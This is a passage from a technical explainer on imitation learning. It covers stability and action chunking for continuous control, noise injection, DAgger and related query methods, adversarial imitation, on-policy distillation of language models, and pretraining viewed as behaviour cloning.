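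Training error is another clue. A model that can't represent a deterministic expert can't fit a large, varied set of its demonstrations exactly, however long it trains. If a model fits the training data almost perfectly but does badly on held-out demonstrations, capacity is not the immediate problem. The path-finding models showed this pattern on most graphs. Replacing the small transformer with GPT-2 Large under ordinary training hardly changed the result on graphs with five paths (19.1 and 19.4 per cent), but changing the training task raised it to 99 per cent.

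If neither more data nor a larger model helps, the inputs may lack information the expert uses, as in the two-door building. If the inputs are complete, the problem may be the training objective or the optimiser.

A persistent error also doesn't show how good the best policy in the class is, because the upper bound on that error is C times that policy's distance from the expert. The small model in the table might contain a policy with an error far below 0.04 that training with log loss didn't select. One check is whether a few demonstrations account for most of the total loss, as the rare task does for policy A. If so, it makes sense to compare several trained candidates by their success over whole runs before concluding that the model is too small.

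## Copying movements and other continuous actions

A steering angle is a real number, so a learner will almost never predict exactly the angle that the expert chose, even if its policy class contains the expert's policy. Suppose the right angle depends on the car's position, measured from 0 to 1, and never changes by more than the position does. With 1,000 evenly spaced recordings, a learner that copies the nearest one is wrong by at most 0.0005, although it will almost never match the expert exactly in a new position.

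This learner gets the worst possible score on the measures used for discrete actions. Its probability of a wrong action is 1, which makes the quadratic bound on its loss useless, and the total variation distance between its runs and the expert's is also 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen with any number of demonstrations n, even while the average size of the error shrinks like 1/n. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but it adds small errors that can also grow during a run.

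A more useful measure is the on-expert error. It is the average distance between the learner's action and the expert's in situations from the expert's runs, summed over all steps. Training with a squared-error loss reduces this error. The main question is how much larger the learner's deviations can become once it acts on its own.

### Stability

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, a set of slides by the same researchers, gives a simple example. The state is a number x, the action is a number a, and the next state is 2x + a. The expert starts at 0 and always chooses a = 0, so it stays at 0. A learner that always chooses a = 0.001 moves to 0.001, then 0.003, then 0.007, and is past 1 after ten steps. If the next state were 0.5x + a instead, the same learner would stay within 0.002 of the expert.

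The second system is stable, which means that the effect of a disturbance dies away. Formally, for any two runs with states x and z and actions a and b,

‖x(t+1) − z(t+1)‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x(1) − z(1)‖ + C·Σ ρ^(t−k)·‖a(k) − b(k)‖

where the sum covers steps k = 1 to t, C is at least 1 and ρ is below 1. If the runs start together and the actions always differ by δ, the states never differ by more than Cδ/(1 − ρ). Stability has much the same role here as recoverability has for discrete actions.

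A system is open-loop stable if this holds when the actions don't depend on the state, and closed-loop stable under a policy if it holds when that policy chooses the actions. If the system is closed-loop stable under the learner's policy, the learner's extra cost is at most a constant times its error on the states the expert visits, regardless of the horizon. This bound holds for any cost that changes gradually with the state and action.

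### Two systems that the data cannot tell apart

One might hope that a stable system and a stabilising expert would be enough to make the learner's policy stable too. Simchowitz and colleagues show that they aren't, using two systems that produce identical demonstrations. The state has two parts, s and y, and the action has two parts, a and b. With one choice of numbers, the systems are:

- System 1: next s = 1.4s + 0.6y + a, next y = −0.6s + 0.2y + b
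- System 2: next s = −0.9s + 0.6y + a, next y = 0.2y + b

Both are open-loop stable. Each has its own expert:

- Expert 1: a = −1.4s − 0.6y, b = 0.6s
- Expert 2: a = 0.9s − 0.6y, b = 0

Each expert brings s to zero in one step and shrinks y to a fifth of its value. In the demonstrations, s is always zero, so both experts choose a = −0.6y and b = 0, and the recordings are the same in both systems. The recordings determine how the learner should respond to y, but not to s.

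Suppose the learner copies the response to y and adds ks to a, where k is a constant. Each step then multiplies a small error in s by 1.4 + k in system 1 and by −0.9 + k in system 2. The error shrinks in system 1 only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, k = −0.25, multiplies the size of the error by 1.15 at every step in either system, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in 50 steps.

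A learner that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. In system 1, an error in s changes y, which then pushes s back towards zero. The expert's response to y cancels this push, so a learner that copies the response also has to correct s directly, and the recordings don't show how to do that.

In the full construction, the initial error comes from a second region where the expert follows an irregular curve that takes it exactly to s = 0. The learner can only estimate this curve, so it lands slightly to one side of 0.

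The theorem covers "simple" policies, in which the action is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that doesn't depend on the state. An ordinary network trained with squared error is typically of this kind. Let ε be the on-expert error that a good learner can achieve with n demonstrations. Any learner restricted to simple policies then has, on at least one problem in the family, an execution error of at least a constant times

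min{ 1.05^H · ε, a cap that depends on how steep and curved the policy may be }

At H = 100, the factor 1.05^H is about 130, so if ε shrinks like 1/n, lengthening the run by 100 steps raises the number of demonstrations needed about 130-fold. Changing the training method doesn't help if the learner still has only recordings, because the result also covers inverse reinforcement learning and methods that are given the reward. The result does depend on the learner not knowing the system, since a learner that knew it was in system 1 could choose a suitable k.

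This is a worst case built for the proof, but ordinary training does fail on it. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a network on such a system by behaviour cloning, the network got worse at controlling the system during training while its validation loss improved. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system is open-loop stable and the effects of random actions don't accumulate. A falling validation loss is therefore even weaker evidence of good control for continuous actions than for discrete ones.

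### Unstable systems and spread-out demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is stable only while the expert controls it, any learner's worst-case execution error is at least a constant times min{2^H · ε, 1}, even if the learner uses randomness or remembers the whole run. Ten more steps multiply the first term by about 1,000. The proof requires a state with enough dimensions, about 43 for a run of 100 steps. According to the slides, unstable systems do occur in aeronautics but are less common in robotic manipulation.

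Better data can avoid the problem. Plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy has an execution error that grows only in proportion to H if the expert stabilises the system and the expert's states are sufficiently spread out at every step after the first. This holds even if the system isn't open-loop stable. In the example with two systems, spread-out data would include states where s isn't zero. At s = 0.1 and y = 0, expert 1 chooses a = −0.14 and expert 2 chooses a = 0.09, so one recording at that state would identify the system.

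### Executing several actions without looking

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that roboticists already use widely. An earlier version was titled *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

The first remedy is action chunking. The policy observes the state, predicts a sequence of actions called a chunk, and executes the whole chunk before it observes the state again. Less frequent feedback can help in an open-loop stable system, although control engineers usually want frequent feedback. If the learner reacts wrongly to its own deviations, reacting less often gives the system time to settle.

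For example, suppose the next state is 0.8x + a, where x is the current deviation and a is the action. The right action is 0, but the learner chooses a = 0.3x, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1. Now suppose the learner plans ahead and wrongly predicts that its actions will halve the deviation at each step, so it plans the actions 0.3x, 0.15x, 0.075x and so on. The table shows what happens to the deviation.

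| Actions per chunk | Deviation after one chunk | Deviation after 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10x | 97x |
| 2 | 1.03x | 2.0x |
| 4 | 0.76x | 0.035x |
| 8 | 0.33x | 0.0013x |

The learner has the same mistaken beliefs in every row. With longer chunks, its planned actions fade out while the real system settles.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The system must be open-loop stable, and the learner's policy must be stable in the learner's model of the system, though that model need not resemble the real system. If the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation from the expert's path, summed over the run, is at most a constant times the squared on-expert error, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy. The bound depends on executing the chunks, so it doesn't cover a learner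 that predicts eight actions but carries out only the first before looking again.

They tested this on a simulated system like the two above, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps and chunks of 1 to 16 actions. Every learner had a training error of at most one in a million. Error still grew exponentially for learners that looked at the state frequently, and longer chunks reduced this growth.

They also used a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The expert was deterministic and the learners saw the full state, which rules out hidden information and experts with several strategies, two common explanations for why chunking helps. They trained networks on 100 demonstrations to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions, then ran each one with every possible chunk length. They trained three networks for each setting and ran each network 50 times. Executing somewhat longer chunks greatly increased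 the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered less. Success fell again for very long chunks. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of 32 leaves the robot without feedback for 1.6 seconds.

The arm was a suitable case because the policy chose target positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the joints to reach them. This controller corrects small disturbances, so the system the policy controls, which includes both the arm and the controller, is open-loop stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, simple chunking performed very badly.

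### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

The second remedy, which doesn't need open-loop stability, adds random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the expert off its usual path, so the recordings show how it recovers. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose, but this method needs no knowledge of the geometry.

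The recordings must contain the action the expert intended, without the noise. Otherwise the learner is trained to imitate the noise, which was catastrophic in HalfCheetah.

Some demonstrations should also be recorded without noise. Suppose the next state is x + a and the expert always chooses a = −x, so it reaches 0 in one step and stays there. If x has many dimensions, random noise of a fixed size almost always moves the expert about the same distance away from 0, so the noisy recordings form a shell around 0 with nothing in the middle. A learner could fit them perfectly and still act wrongly at 0, where the undisturbed expert spends nearly all its time.

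Zhang and colleagues therefore analyse a mixture in which half of the demonstrations are noisy. The expert must stabilise the system, the system and the policies must be smooth, and the noise size σ must be below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. The total squared deviation is then at most a constant times

(H/σ²) · (squared error on the mixed demonstrations)

The error therefore grows linearly in H instead of exponentially, and more noise helps, up to the limit. With enough data and no unusually heavy tails in the learner's errors, the factor of H mostly disappears. The noise doesn't have to push the expert in every direction, because a learner's mistakes affect the state through its actions, as the noise does. The directions in which errors would grow fastest are also the ones in which the noise moves the state most.

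In HalfCheetah, with runs of 300 steps and half of the demonstrations noisy, cloning with large enough noise matched methods that collect demonstrations in several rounds, including DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner's own runs. Performance generally improved with larger noise, even when the noise changed each part of the action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The share of noisy demonstrations mattered little once there were enough of them. In Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, cloning with noise was more reliable than the methods that used several rounds. The experts in these tests were programs, so the noise couldn't tire or bother them as it might a person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous tasks.

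### Generative policies

A diffusion model produces an action by starting from random numbers and refining them over several steps. It can therefore represent an expert that sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A network trained with squared error would average the two and drive into the obstacle. Avoiding this averaging is the usual reason for using generative policies such as diffusion models.

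Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that randomized policies may also help when the expert is deterministic. Suppose x is the current deviation, a is the learner's action, and the next state is either 1.1x + a or −1.1x + a, but the learner doesn't know which. No smooth response to x is safe in both cases. But a policy that chooses a = 1.1x or a = −1.1x at random at each step, with equal probability, has a 50% chance of reducing the deviation to zero, where it then stays. Otherwise, the deviation becomes 2.2 times larger. The chance that any deviation remains after ten steps is about one in 1,000, but in that case a deviation that began at 0.001 will have grown to about 2.7.

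Random choice thus replaces a steadily growing error with a rare but large one. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth random policies, errors still grow considerably in the worst case, though the large ones are rare. Their evidence that real diffusion policies benefit from randomness in this way is preliminary. On their difficult stable system, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But there is no obvious reason why training on a deterministic expert would teach a policy to act randomly, so the improvement may have another cause.

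Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, train a generative policy to predict short sequences of simple feedback controllers, each of which steers the system back towards a demonstrated path. They add noise to the recorded states during training, and the learner adds the same kind of noise to its observations when it runs. If the generative model is accurate enough, the learner's states at each step have nearly the same distribution as the expert's, even when the expert uses several strategies.

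In a test on a simulated quadrotor, adding the feedback controllers improved performance at every noise level and number of demonstrations tested (1, 3, 5 and 10). One demonstration with controllers and strong noise gave better average results than ten demonstrations without either, though its results varied widely between training runs. Someone has to design the controllers by hand or compute them from a simulator.

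### The number and variety of demonstrations

None of these remedies prepares a robot for a kitchen or a cup unlike any in its training data. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how well robots handled new environments and objects after training on different combinations of the two, with up to four objects per environment. Using several objects per environment improved the results when there were only a few environments, but with 16 environments it had a negligible advantage over using one.

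The paper recommends using as many environments as possible, with a different object in each. About 32 environment-object pairs were generally enough for a policy to work in new environments with unfamiliar objects. This is an empirical finding about the tasks tested and carries no guarantee.

### Choosing a remedy

A simple first test is to replay a recorded sequence of actions from two slightly different starting positions, without feedback. If the two paths converge, the system is probably open-loop stable, at least near those paths.

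| Situation | First remedy to try | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The replayed paths come together | Action chunking | The robot can't react to surprises during a chunk |
| The paths move apart, but the expert can recover from small pushes | Noise during about half of the demonstrations | Pushing the system must be safe |
| The paths move apart, and a low-level controller is available | Learn target positions and let the controller track them | Someone must design or compute the controller |
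| The expert uses several distinct strategies | A generative policy, usually with chunking | It doesn't guarantee stability by itself |
| The robot works in familiar places but fails in new ones | Demonstrations in more environments | Collecting them takes more effort |

Chunk length and noise size both need tuning in practice, because the theorems don't specify their constants. For Humanoid, where the expert could fall over, Zhang and colleagues raised the noise until the demonstrations contained about 80 per cent of the maximum number of steps.

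Chunking and noise can work together. Adding noise to half of the demonstrations also helped in the tool-hanging task. But the two conflict when chunks are long, because the expert in a noisy demonstration later responds to disturbances that hadn't happened when the chunk began, and the learner can't predict those responses. If pushing the expert off course is unsafe and no suitable controller exists, the remaining option is to let the learner act and have the expert correct it.

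## Letting the learner act while the expert corrects it

The standard method of this kind is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It repeats behaviour cloning on a growing dataset.

1. The expert performs the task a few times, and the learner clones the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached.
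3. These situations join the data, paired with the expert's actions rather than the learner's.
4. A new policy trains on all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.
5. After the last round, a test on fresh runs selects the best of the policies.

If the learner drifts onto the verge in one round, the next round's training data include examples of being on the verge, along with the expert's steering corrections for getting back to the road.

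Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros. with randomly generated stages. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner received only screen features and its own recent actions, and used four linear classifiers, one per button. Each of 20 rounds added 5,000 labelled situations. The score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished a stage, which is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

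More recordings of the expert didn't improve the clone. It often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and never showed how to jump from right beside it. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those situations, and the score rose to 2,980.

In a variant, the expert took over decisions during the learner's runs with a probability that halved each round. This variant scored 3,030, perhaps because the expert freed Mario sooner when he got stuck, so the data contained fewer copies of the same position. When the probability fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower. Some help from the expert can make the early runs more informative, but too much keeps the learner from reaching the situations its own mistakes lead to.

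### The reduction to online learning

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions under changing conditions. In each round, an algorithm chooses a policy, then receives a loss function that determines the policy's loss. Its regret here is its average loss minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. This differs from regret relative to the expert. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever loss functions it receives.

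To apply this to imitation, let a policy's loss in round i be the rate at which it disagrees with the expert in the situations that round i's policy reaches. The argument then has four steps.

1. Let ε_K be the error rate of the best single policy on the situations from all K rounds, and γ_K the regret. The average loss over the rounds is at most ε_K + γ_K.
2. Each round's loss is the current policy's error rate in situations it reached itself.
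3. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so its error rate on its own runs is at most ε_K + γ_K.
4. If one wrong action costs at most u points when the expert takes over afterwards, this policy's expected loss of reward is at most uH(ε_K + γ_K).

DAgger's rule of training on all the data collected so far is the algorithm called Follow-the-Leader. Its regret shrinks roughly like 1/K if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. About uH rounds are therefore enough to keep the regret's contribution to a constant number of points. With u = 2, H = 100 and ε_K = 0.001, the first term is 0.2 points. If the regret is exactly 1/K, 200 rounds bring the second term down to one point. These figures assume unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the basic proof needs on the order of u²H² rounds.

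The guarantee is weak when ε_K is large, and nobody knows ε_K in advance. It can be large because poor early policies may reach strange situations, and one policy then has to handle both these and the ordinary ones. Rajaraman and colleagues warn that regret guarantees may not give equally strong statistical guarantees, because ε_K is hard to evaluate. The proof also doesn't directly cover the neural networks people now train this way, because their usual training loss isn't convex in the weights.

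### When corrections help

The side-road task of Foster and colleagues showed that corrections have no general advantage over cloning with the log loss if the policy class contains the expert's policy and shares parameters across steps. But that task is a worst case, and corrections may help much more on an individual task.

One exception is a learner with a separate policy for each step. Suppose the bad state in the earlier task now has an exit, which opens only if the learner presses the right one of 1,000 buttons, and the right button differs from step to step. The expert never enters the bad state, so the recordings don't show which button to press, and a clone that falls in usually stays there. A learner that has been there and asked the expert which button to press can leave at the next step, so it loses only about two points per error. At an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the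 expected loss drops from nearly 4.9 points to about 0.2.

In forward training, the learner trains a policy for step 1, runs it to reach step 2, asks the expert what to do there, trains a policy for step 2, and so on. Each policy is therefore trained on the situations the learner will actually meet. With n expert answers at each step and a class Π_h of rules for step h, the error rate in those situations is of order log|Π_h|/n. The loss is then of order uH·log|Π_h|/n, compared with a worst case of H²·log|Π_h|/n for cloning with the same number of expert actions, nH. The reduction is large when u is much smaller than H, but forward training takes H rounds, which is impractical for long runs.

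Corrections can also help when the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy. Cloning chooses the policy that best matches the expert on the expert's runs, even if that policy does badly when it acts on its own, whereas DAgger also trains on the learner's runs. The Mario learner is probably an example, because linear rules based on the screen can't reproduce a planner that knows the game's internal state. But if every policy in the class makes many errors in the situations it reaches, ε_K stays large and so does the bound.

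### Representing values instead of actions

Viano and colleagues show that corrections can reduce how much the learner has to represent. Suppose an expert driver passes 30 junctions, each with two equally good roads, and always makes the same choice at a given junction. There are 2^30 possible drivers of this kind, and a policy has to encode which one it is copying. They all share the same value function, which gives the expected reward from each action if the expert decides everything afterwards. It assigns the same value to both good roads and lower values to wrong turnings.

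Their algorithm, OVI, learns one step of the task at a time:

1. It runs the policies for the earlier steps and asks the expert for an action in each situation reached.
2. From a class of candidate value functions, it finds the one that rates the expert's answers furthest above the learner's choices.
3. It makes the actions that this function rates highly more probable, and returns to step 2 of this list many times.

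Suppose the search finds no candidate value function that rates the expert noticeably above the learner. If the candidates include the expert's true value function, the learner must earn nearly as much reward as the expert, even if it chooses different actions.

Recordings alone can't achieve this. For any number X, Viano and colleagues construct tasks with about X states, two decisions per run and only two candidate value functions. On these tasks, every offline learner needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations to come within ε of the expert's reward, while OVI succeeds after one query in a state the expert never visits. Knowing the reward function is not enough either, even with queries, because it identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them.

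In four standard control tasks, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Each method had ten demonstrations or ten rounds of queries, and results were averaged over 50 training runs. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the network shrank. OVI performed well even with two units per layer. These results are only early evidence for the theory, because the tasks are small and the experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps.

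OVI's guarantee also requires many expert queries, with the number growing like H⁵/ε⁴ if each run's total reward is at most 1. A variant that reuses the expert's answers while collecting new learner runs lowers this to H³/ε², though it still needs as many runs as before. In one synthetic task, OVI approached the expert's reward much faster than DAgger did, but its distribution over runs got no closer to the expert's. OVI therefore doesn't suit someone who needs the learner to behave as the expert does.

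### Practising without the expert

Sometimes the expert has left only recordings, but the learner can still act in the world or a simulator. It can then try to reproduce the expert's distribution of situations as well as its actions. Rajaraman and colleagues describe many such methods as a contest:

minimise over policies π, maximise over rewards r: J_r(expert) − J_r(π)

Here J_r is the average total reward under r, and the recordings give an estimate of the expert's J_r. One part of the system, often called the critic, searches for a reward that gives the expert a higher total than the learner. The learner then practises to increase its own total. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is the best-known example. If the recordings contain no driving on the verge, the critic can penalize it, and the learner can learn by trial and error how to return to the road.

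The simplest version uses the frequency of each situation in N demonstrations as its estimate. If there are |S| states and the learner knows the dynamics (how the world responds to each action), the loss is of order H√(|S|/N), compared with a worst case of |S|H²/N for cloning. Ignoring constants, the first bound is smaller when N is below |S|H². This fits the finding that adversarial methods often beat cloning when demonstrations are scarce.

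Rajaraman and colleagues analyse a method called MIMIC-MD, which combines counting with exact calculation to reach a loss of order |S|H^(3/2)/N. The exponent comes from three steps:

1. Half of the demonstrations show what the expert does in some states. With known dynamics, the method can calculate exactly how often the expert makes runs that stay within those states.
2. The remaining runs are at most a share of about |S|H/N. The method estimates their situations from the other half of the demonstrations.
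3. Because this share is so small, the error at each step is only about √(|S|/N × |S|H/N) = |S|√H/N. Adding up H steps gives |S|H^(3/2)/N.

MIMIC-MD then searches for a policy whose situations match the combined estimate. In tasks with three states and a reward only at the end, knowing both the dynamics and that the expert is optimal lowers the rate to 1/N, which doesn't grow with H. If the dynamics are unknown, the expert's optimality doesn't improve the worst case. These improvements apply when the states can be listed in a table and the policy has a separate rule for each step.

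In practice, the learner usually has to learn the dynamics by trial. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists rates for problems with a small, finite set of states and a deterministic expert. With 12 states, two actions, 100 steps and a target gap of 1 per cent of the total reward, cloning needs about 120,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. A method that learns the dynamics needs about 12,000 demonstrations but 288 million practice runs. Trading demonstrations for practice runs at this rate makes sense in a fast simulator but not on a real robot.

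For general classes and experts that may act at random, the paper proves that its 2025 method needs about σ²·log|R|/ε² demonstrations, where R is the class of candidate rewards and σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward. The comparable number for cloning has log|Π| in place of log|R|. Practice therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed if describing the expert's goal takes fewer parameters than describing how it acts. The method also requires practice runs, and their number grows with the complexity of the dynamics.

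### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning can also produce an imitator by finding a policy that does well under the reward it recovers. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a version that adds a bonus for randomness, so that each reward has exactly one best policy. They prove that with unlimited data, this version gives the same result as training with the log loss on the class of these best policies.

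With limited data, the two losses for a recorded run differ because of luck in whether the next states were better or worse than expected. This difference averages out over many runs. It is zero in a deterministic world, so there the two methods are equivalent on any set of recordings. In a random world, the contest between critic and learner is still a convex problem, while the log-loss version generally isn't.

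When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the excess KL divergence over whole runs, compared with the best policy in the class, shrinks like 1/n. Earlier results for this kind of method gave only 1/√n. The faster rate holds even if the class doesn't contain the expert's policy. It matters less if the only goal is reward, because a KL divergence of order 1/n still allows a reward gap of order 1/√n. The method's main advantage over ordinary cloning is that it may need only a few feature weights to describe the expert.

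### On-policy distillation

For language models, the expert can be another model. On-policy distillation trains a student model on text it generated, with a teacher model scoring every token.

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the same text and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.
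4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

As in DAgger, the learner gets corrections in situations it reached itself. This addresses exposure bias, the mismatch between the text a model sees in training and the text it produces in use. A teacher model doesn't tire as a human driver would, and it can give probabilities for every possible next token. The usual procedure trains on fresh text each time, whereas DAgger keeps all the earlier data.

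Training can reduce either direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first, as the log loss does, and reverse KL puts the student's first. Suppose a sentence has two good next words and one bad one, and two students have these probabilities:

| | First good word | Second good word | Bad word | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
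| Broad student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, which uses both good words but also often writes the bad one, while reverse KL favours the narrow student, which avoids the bad word but almost never uses the second good one. Reverse KL is the more natural choice when avoiding errors matters more than variety.

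The two directions also suit different sources of text. The forward divergence between whole answers is the sum of the token-level forward divergences, averaged over text the teacher wrote, so cloning the teacher's answers reduces it. The reverse divergence is the sum of the token-level reverse divergences, averaged over text the student wrote, so on-policy distillation with reverse KL reduces it.

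Memory also affects the choice. A comparison over the whole vocabulary needs one number for every possible token at every position, which takes a lot of memory for a long chain of reasoning. The common alternative uses only the token the student wrote and calculates log(student's probability / teacher's probability). On average this equals the reverse KL, but single values can be extreme. If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the value is 0.22. If the probabilities are 0.2 and one in a million, the value is 12.2, and a few such tokens can dominate an update.

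Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, measured these effects with a student of 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher of 7 billion. These are average scores on three sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.27 |
| Reverse KL | 46.79 |
| Forward KL on the teacher's most probable tokens | 1.40 |
| A mixture of the two directions | 47.90 |
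| Reverse KL with extreme values capped | 47.86 |
| Trust-region method | 49.85 |

The forward KL behind the collapse to 1.40 was computed over only part of the vocabulary, which biases the estimate, so the collapse doesn't show that forward KL is generally bad. The trust-region method uses reverse KL mainly on tokens whose probability under the teacher isn't far below that under the student. On the others, it uses forward KL over the teacher's most probable tokens.

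The benefit varies greatly between pairs of student and teacher models. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary on-policy distillation raised the average score of one student, a base model with a lot of room to improve, from 12.49 to 31.52 on five mathematics tests. In another pair, the student had already trained on reasoning and gained only 0.62 points.

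On-policy training is also expensive, because the student must keep writing new text. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, instead trained students on the teacher's text, using both the token the teacher wrote and its full set of probabilities as targets. Across seven pairs of models, they report better results than on-policy methods at 9.7 times lower training cost. Adding the single-token target made the student match the teacher less well on the teacher's text, but the reduction in exposure bias was larger than this loss. They suggest that the single-token target discourages risky choices where one wrong token ruins an answer, while the full probabilities preserve variety elsewhere. Someone choosing a method should therefore try a well-tuned offline baseline before on-policy training.

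### Teachers on unfamiliar text

DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert knows what to do wherever the learner ends up. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having teachers finish answers that students had started. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers:

| Share of the student's answer already written | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
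| None | 60.99 | 46.63 |
| Half | 28.91 | 37.08 |
| Nine-tenths | 22.36 | 36.51 |

This measures recoverability almost directly, since the teacher takes over after the student's decisions. But the experiment didn't include answers that the teacher itself had started, so the drop may partly reflect long or difficult beginnings rather than the fact that another model wrote them.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, had the teacher and the student each continue the student's answer from the same point. The teacher's uncertainty about the next token fell along its own continuation but not along the student's, so text length alone doesn't explain the difference. However, lower uncertainty doesn't guarantee more accurate corrections.

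One remedy is to first train the teacher to complete students' unfinished answers. Zhang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, rewarding teachers when they reached the correct answer. Qwen3-4B's accuracy when continuing from halfway through a student's answer rose from 28.91 to 49.88 per cent, although its accuracy from scratch fell by 6.6 points. Its student then scored 35.30 instead of 31.52. In the teacher-student pair that had gained only 0.62 points, the total gain rose to 3.65. This method requires problems whose answers a program can check, which are available in mathematics but not for most writing.

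### Combining the expert's text with the learner's

Another remedy is to mix corrections with demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues let the teacher continue for several tokens from selected points in the student's answer. A longer continuation gives less noisy training targets but moves further from text the student would write. Their bound on the error has the form A/m + Bm for a continuation of m tokens, where A measures noise and B measures how quickly the teacher and student diverge. The bound is smallest at m = √(A/B), so the best length halves if the two diverge four times as fast. In their experiments, choosing the length separately at each point improved on ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics and programming.

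In *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the student writes until the teacher assigns too low a probability to one of the student's reasoning steps. The limit is less strict where the teacher is uncertain. The method then goes back to just before the step where the probability fell most sharply, and the teacher writes a correct continuation from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the correction after it, which shows the student how to recover. In tests with two teachers and three students, reasoning performance improved by about 3 per cent on average. The results support combining student and teacher writing in these tasks, but they don't establish the best mix for other kinds of imitation.

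### Choosing a method by the available access

The guarantees in this table need the conditions described above, especially a suitable policy, reward or value class.

| Available access | Method | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Behaviour cloning with the log loss | With shared parameters and a class that contains the expert, the gap doesn't grow with H as a share of the total reward |
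| Recordings and known dynamics | Matching the expert's distribution of situations | For tables of states, the worst-case loss grows with H^(3/2) instead of H² |
| Recordings and a place to practise | Adversarial imitation or inverse reinforcement learning | Fewer demonstrations if the reward is simpler than the policy, at the cost of many practice runs |
| An expert who answers in the learner's situations | DAgger | A loss of at most uH times the learner's error rate on its own runs, which helps if mistakes are recoverable |
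| The same expert, and a class containing its value function | OVI | A smaller network can match the expert's reward, though not necessarily its behaviour |
| A teacher model that gives token probabilities | On-policy distillation | Corrections on the student's own text, if the teacher is reliable there |
| A teacher model that also continues the student's text | Distillation with teacher continuations or backtracking | Examples of recovery and more reliable training targets |

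## Language models as imitators of human text

Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, teaches the model to predict the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that this is behaviour cloning, with human writers as the expert. Later stages often add reinforcement learning, so the theory of imitation applies most directly to base models, which have had only pretraining.

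### Which conditions hold

Language models meet several of the conditions behind the more encouraging results almost exactly. Pretraining minimises the log loss. A transformer shares its parameters across steps, because it uses the same weights at every position. Its actions are tokens from a fixed list, so it can match a writer's choice exactly, while a robot copying a steering angle can't.

Realizability is much more doubtful, because it requires some setting of the weights to match human writers' probabilities after every possible prefix. Nobody can check this, and it is unlikely to hold for a network of limited size and context length. Without realizability, minimizing the log loss can produce a policy that is on the order of H times as far from the expert as the best available policy.

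Human text comes from many authors, not a single expert. This matters little mathematically, because picking a random author and letting them write amounts to a single stochastic expert. But it means that the slower rate for stochastic experts applies to language models, and that matching the expert includes matching its errors. A perfect imitator of the web would misspell words, repeat rumours and make arithmetic mistakes as often as the web's authors do. People also start the model from prompts that differ from the openings of web pages, so even the first state may come from a different distribution than in training.

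The people who wrote a language model's training text knew things that the text doesn't show, such as what they had just seen or looked up, so the model has to imitate them without that hidden information.

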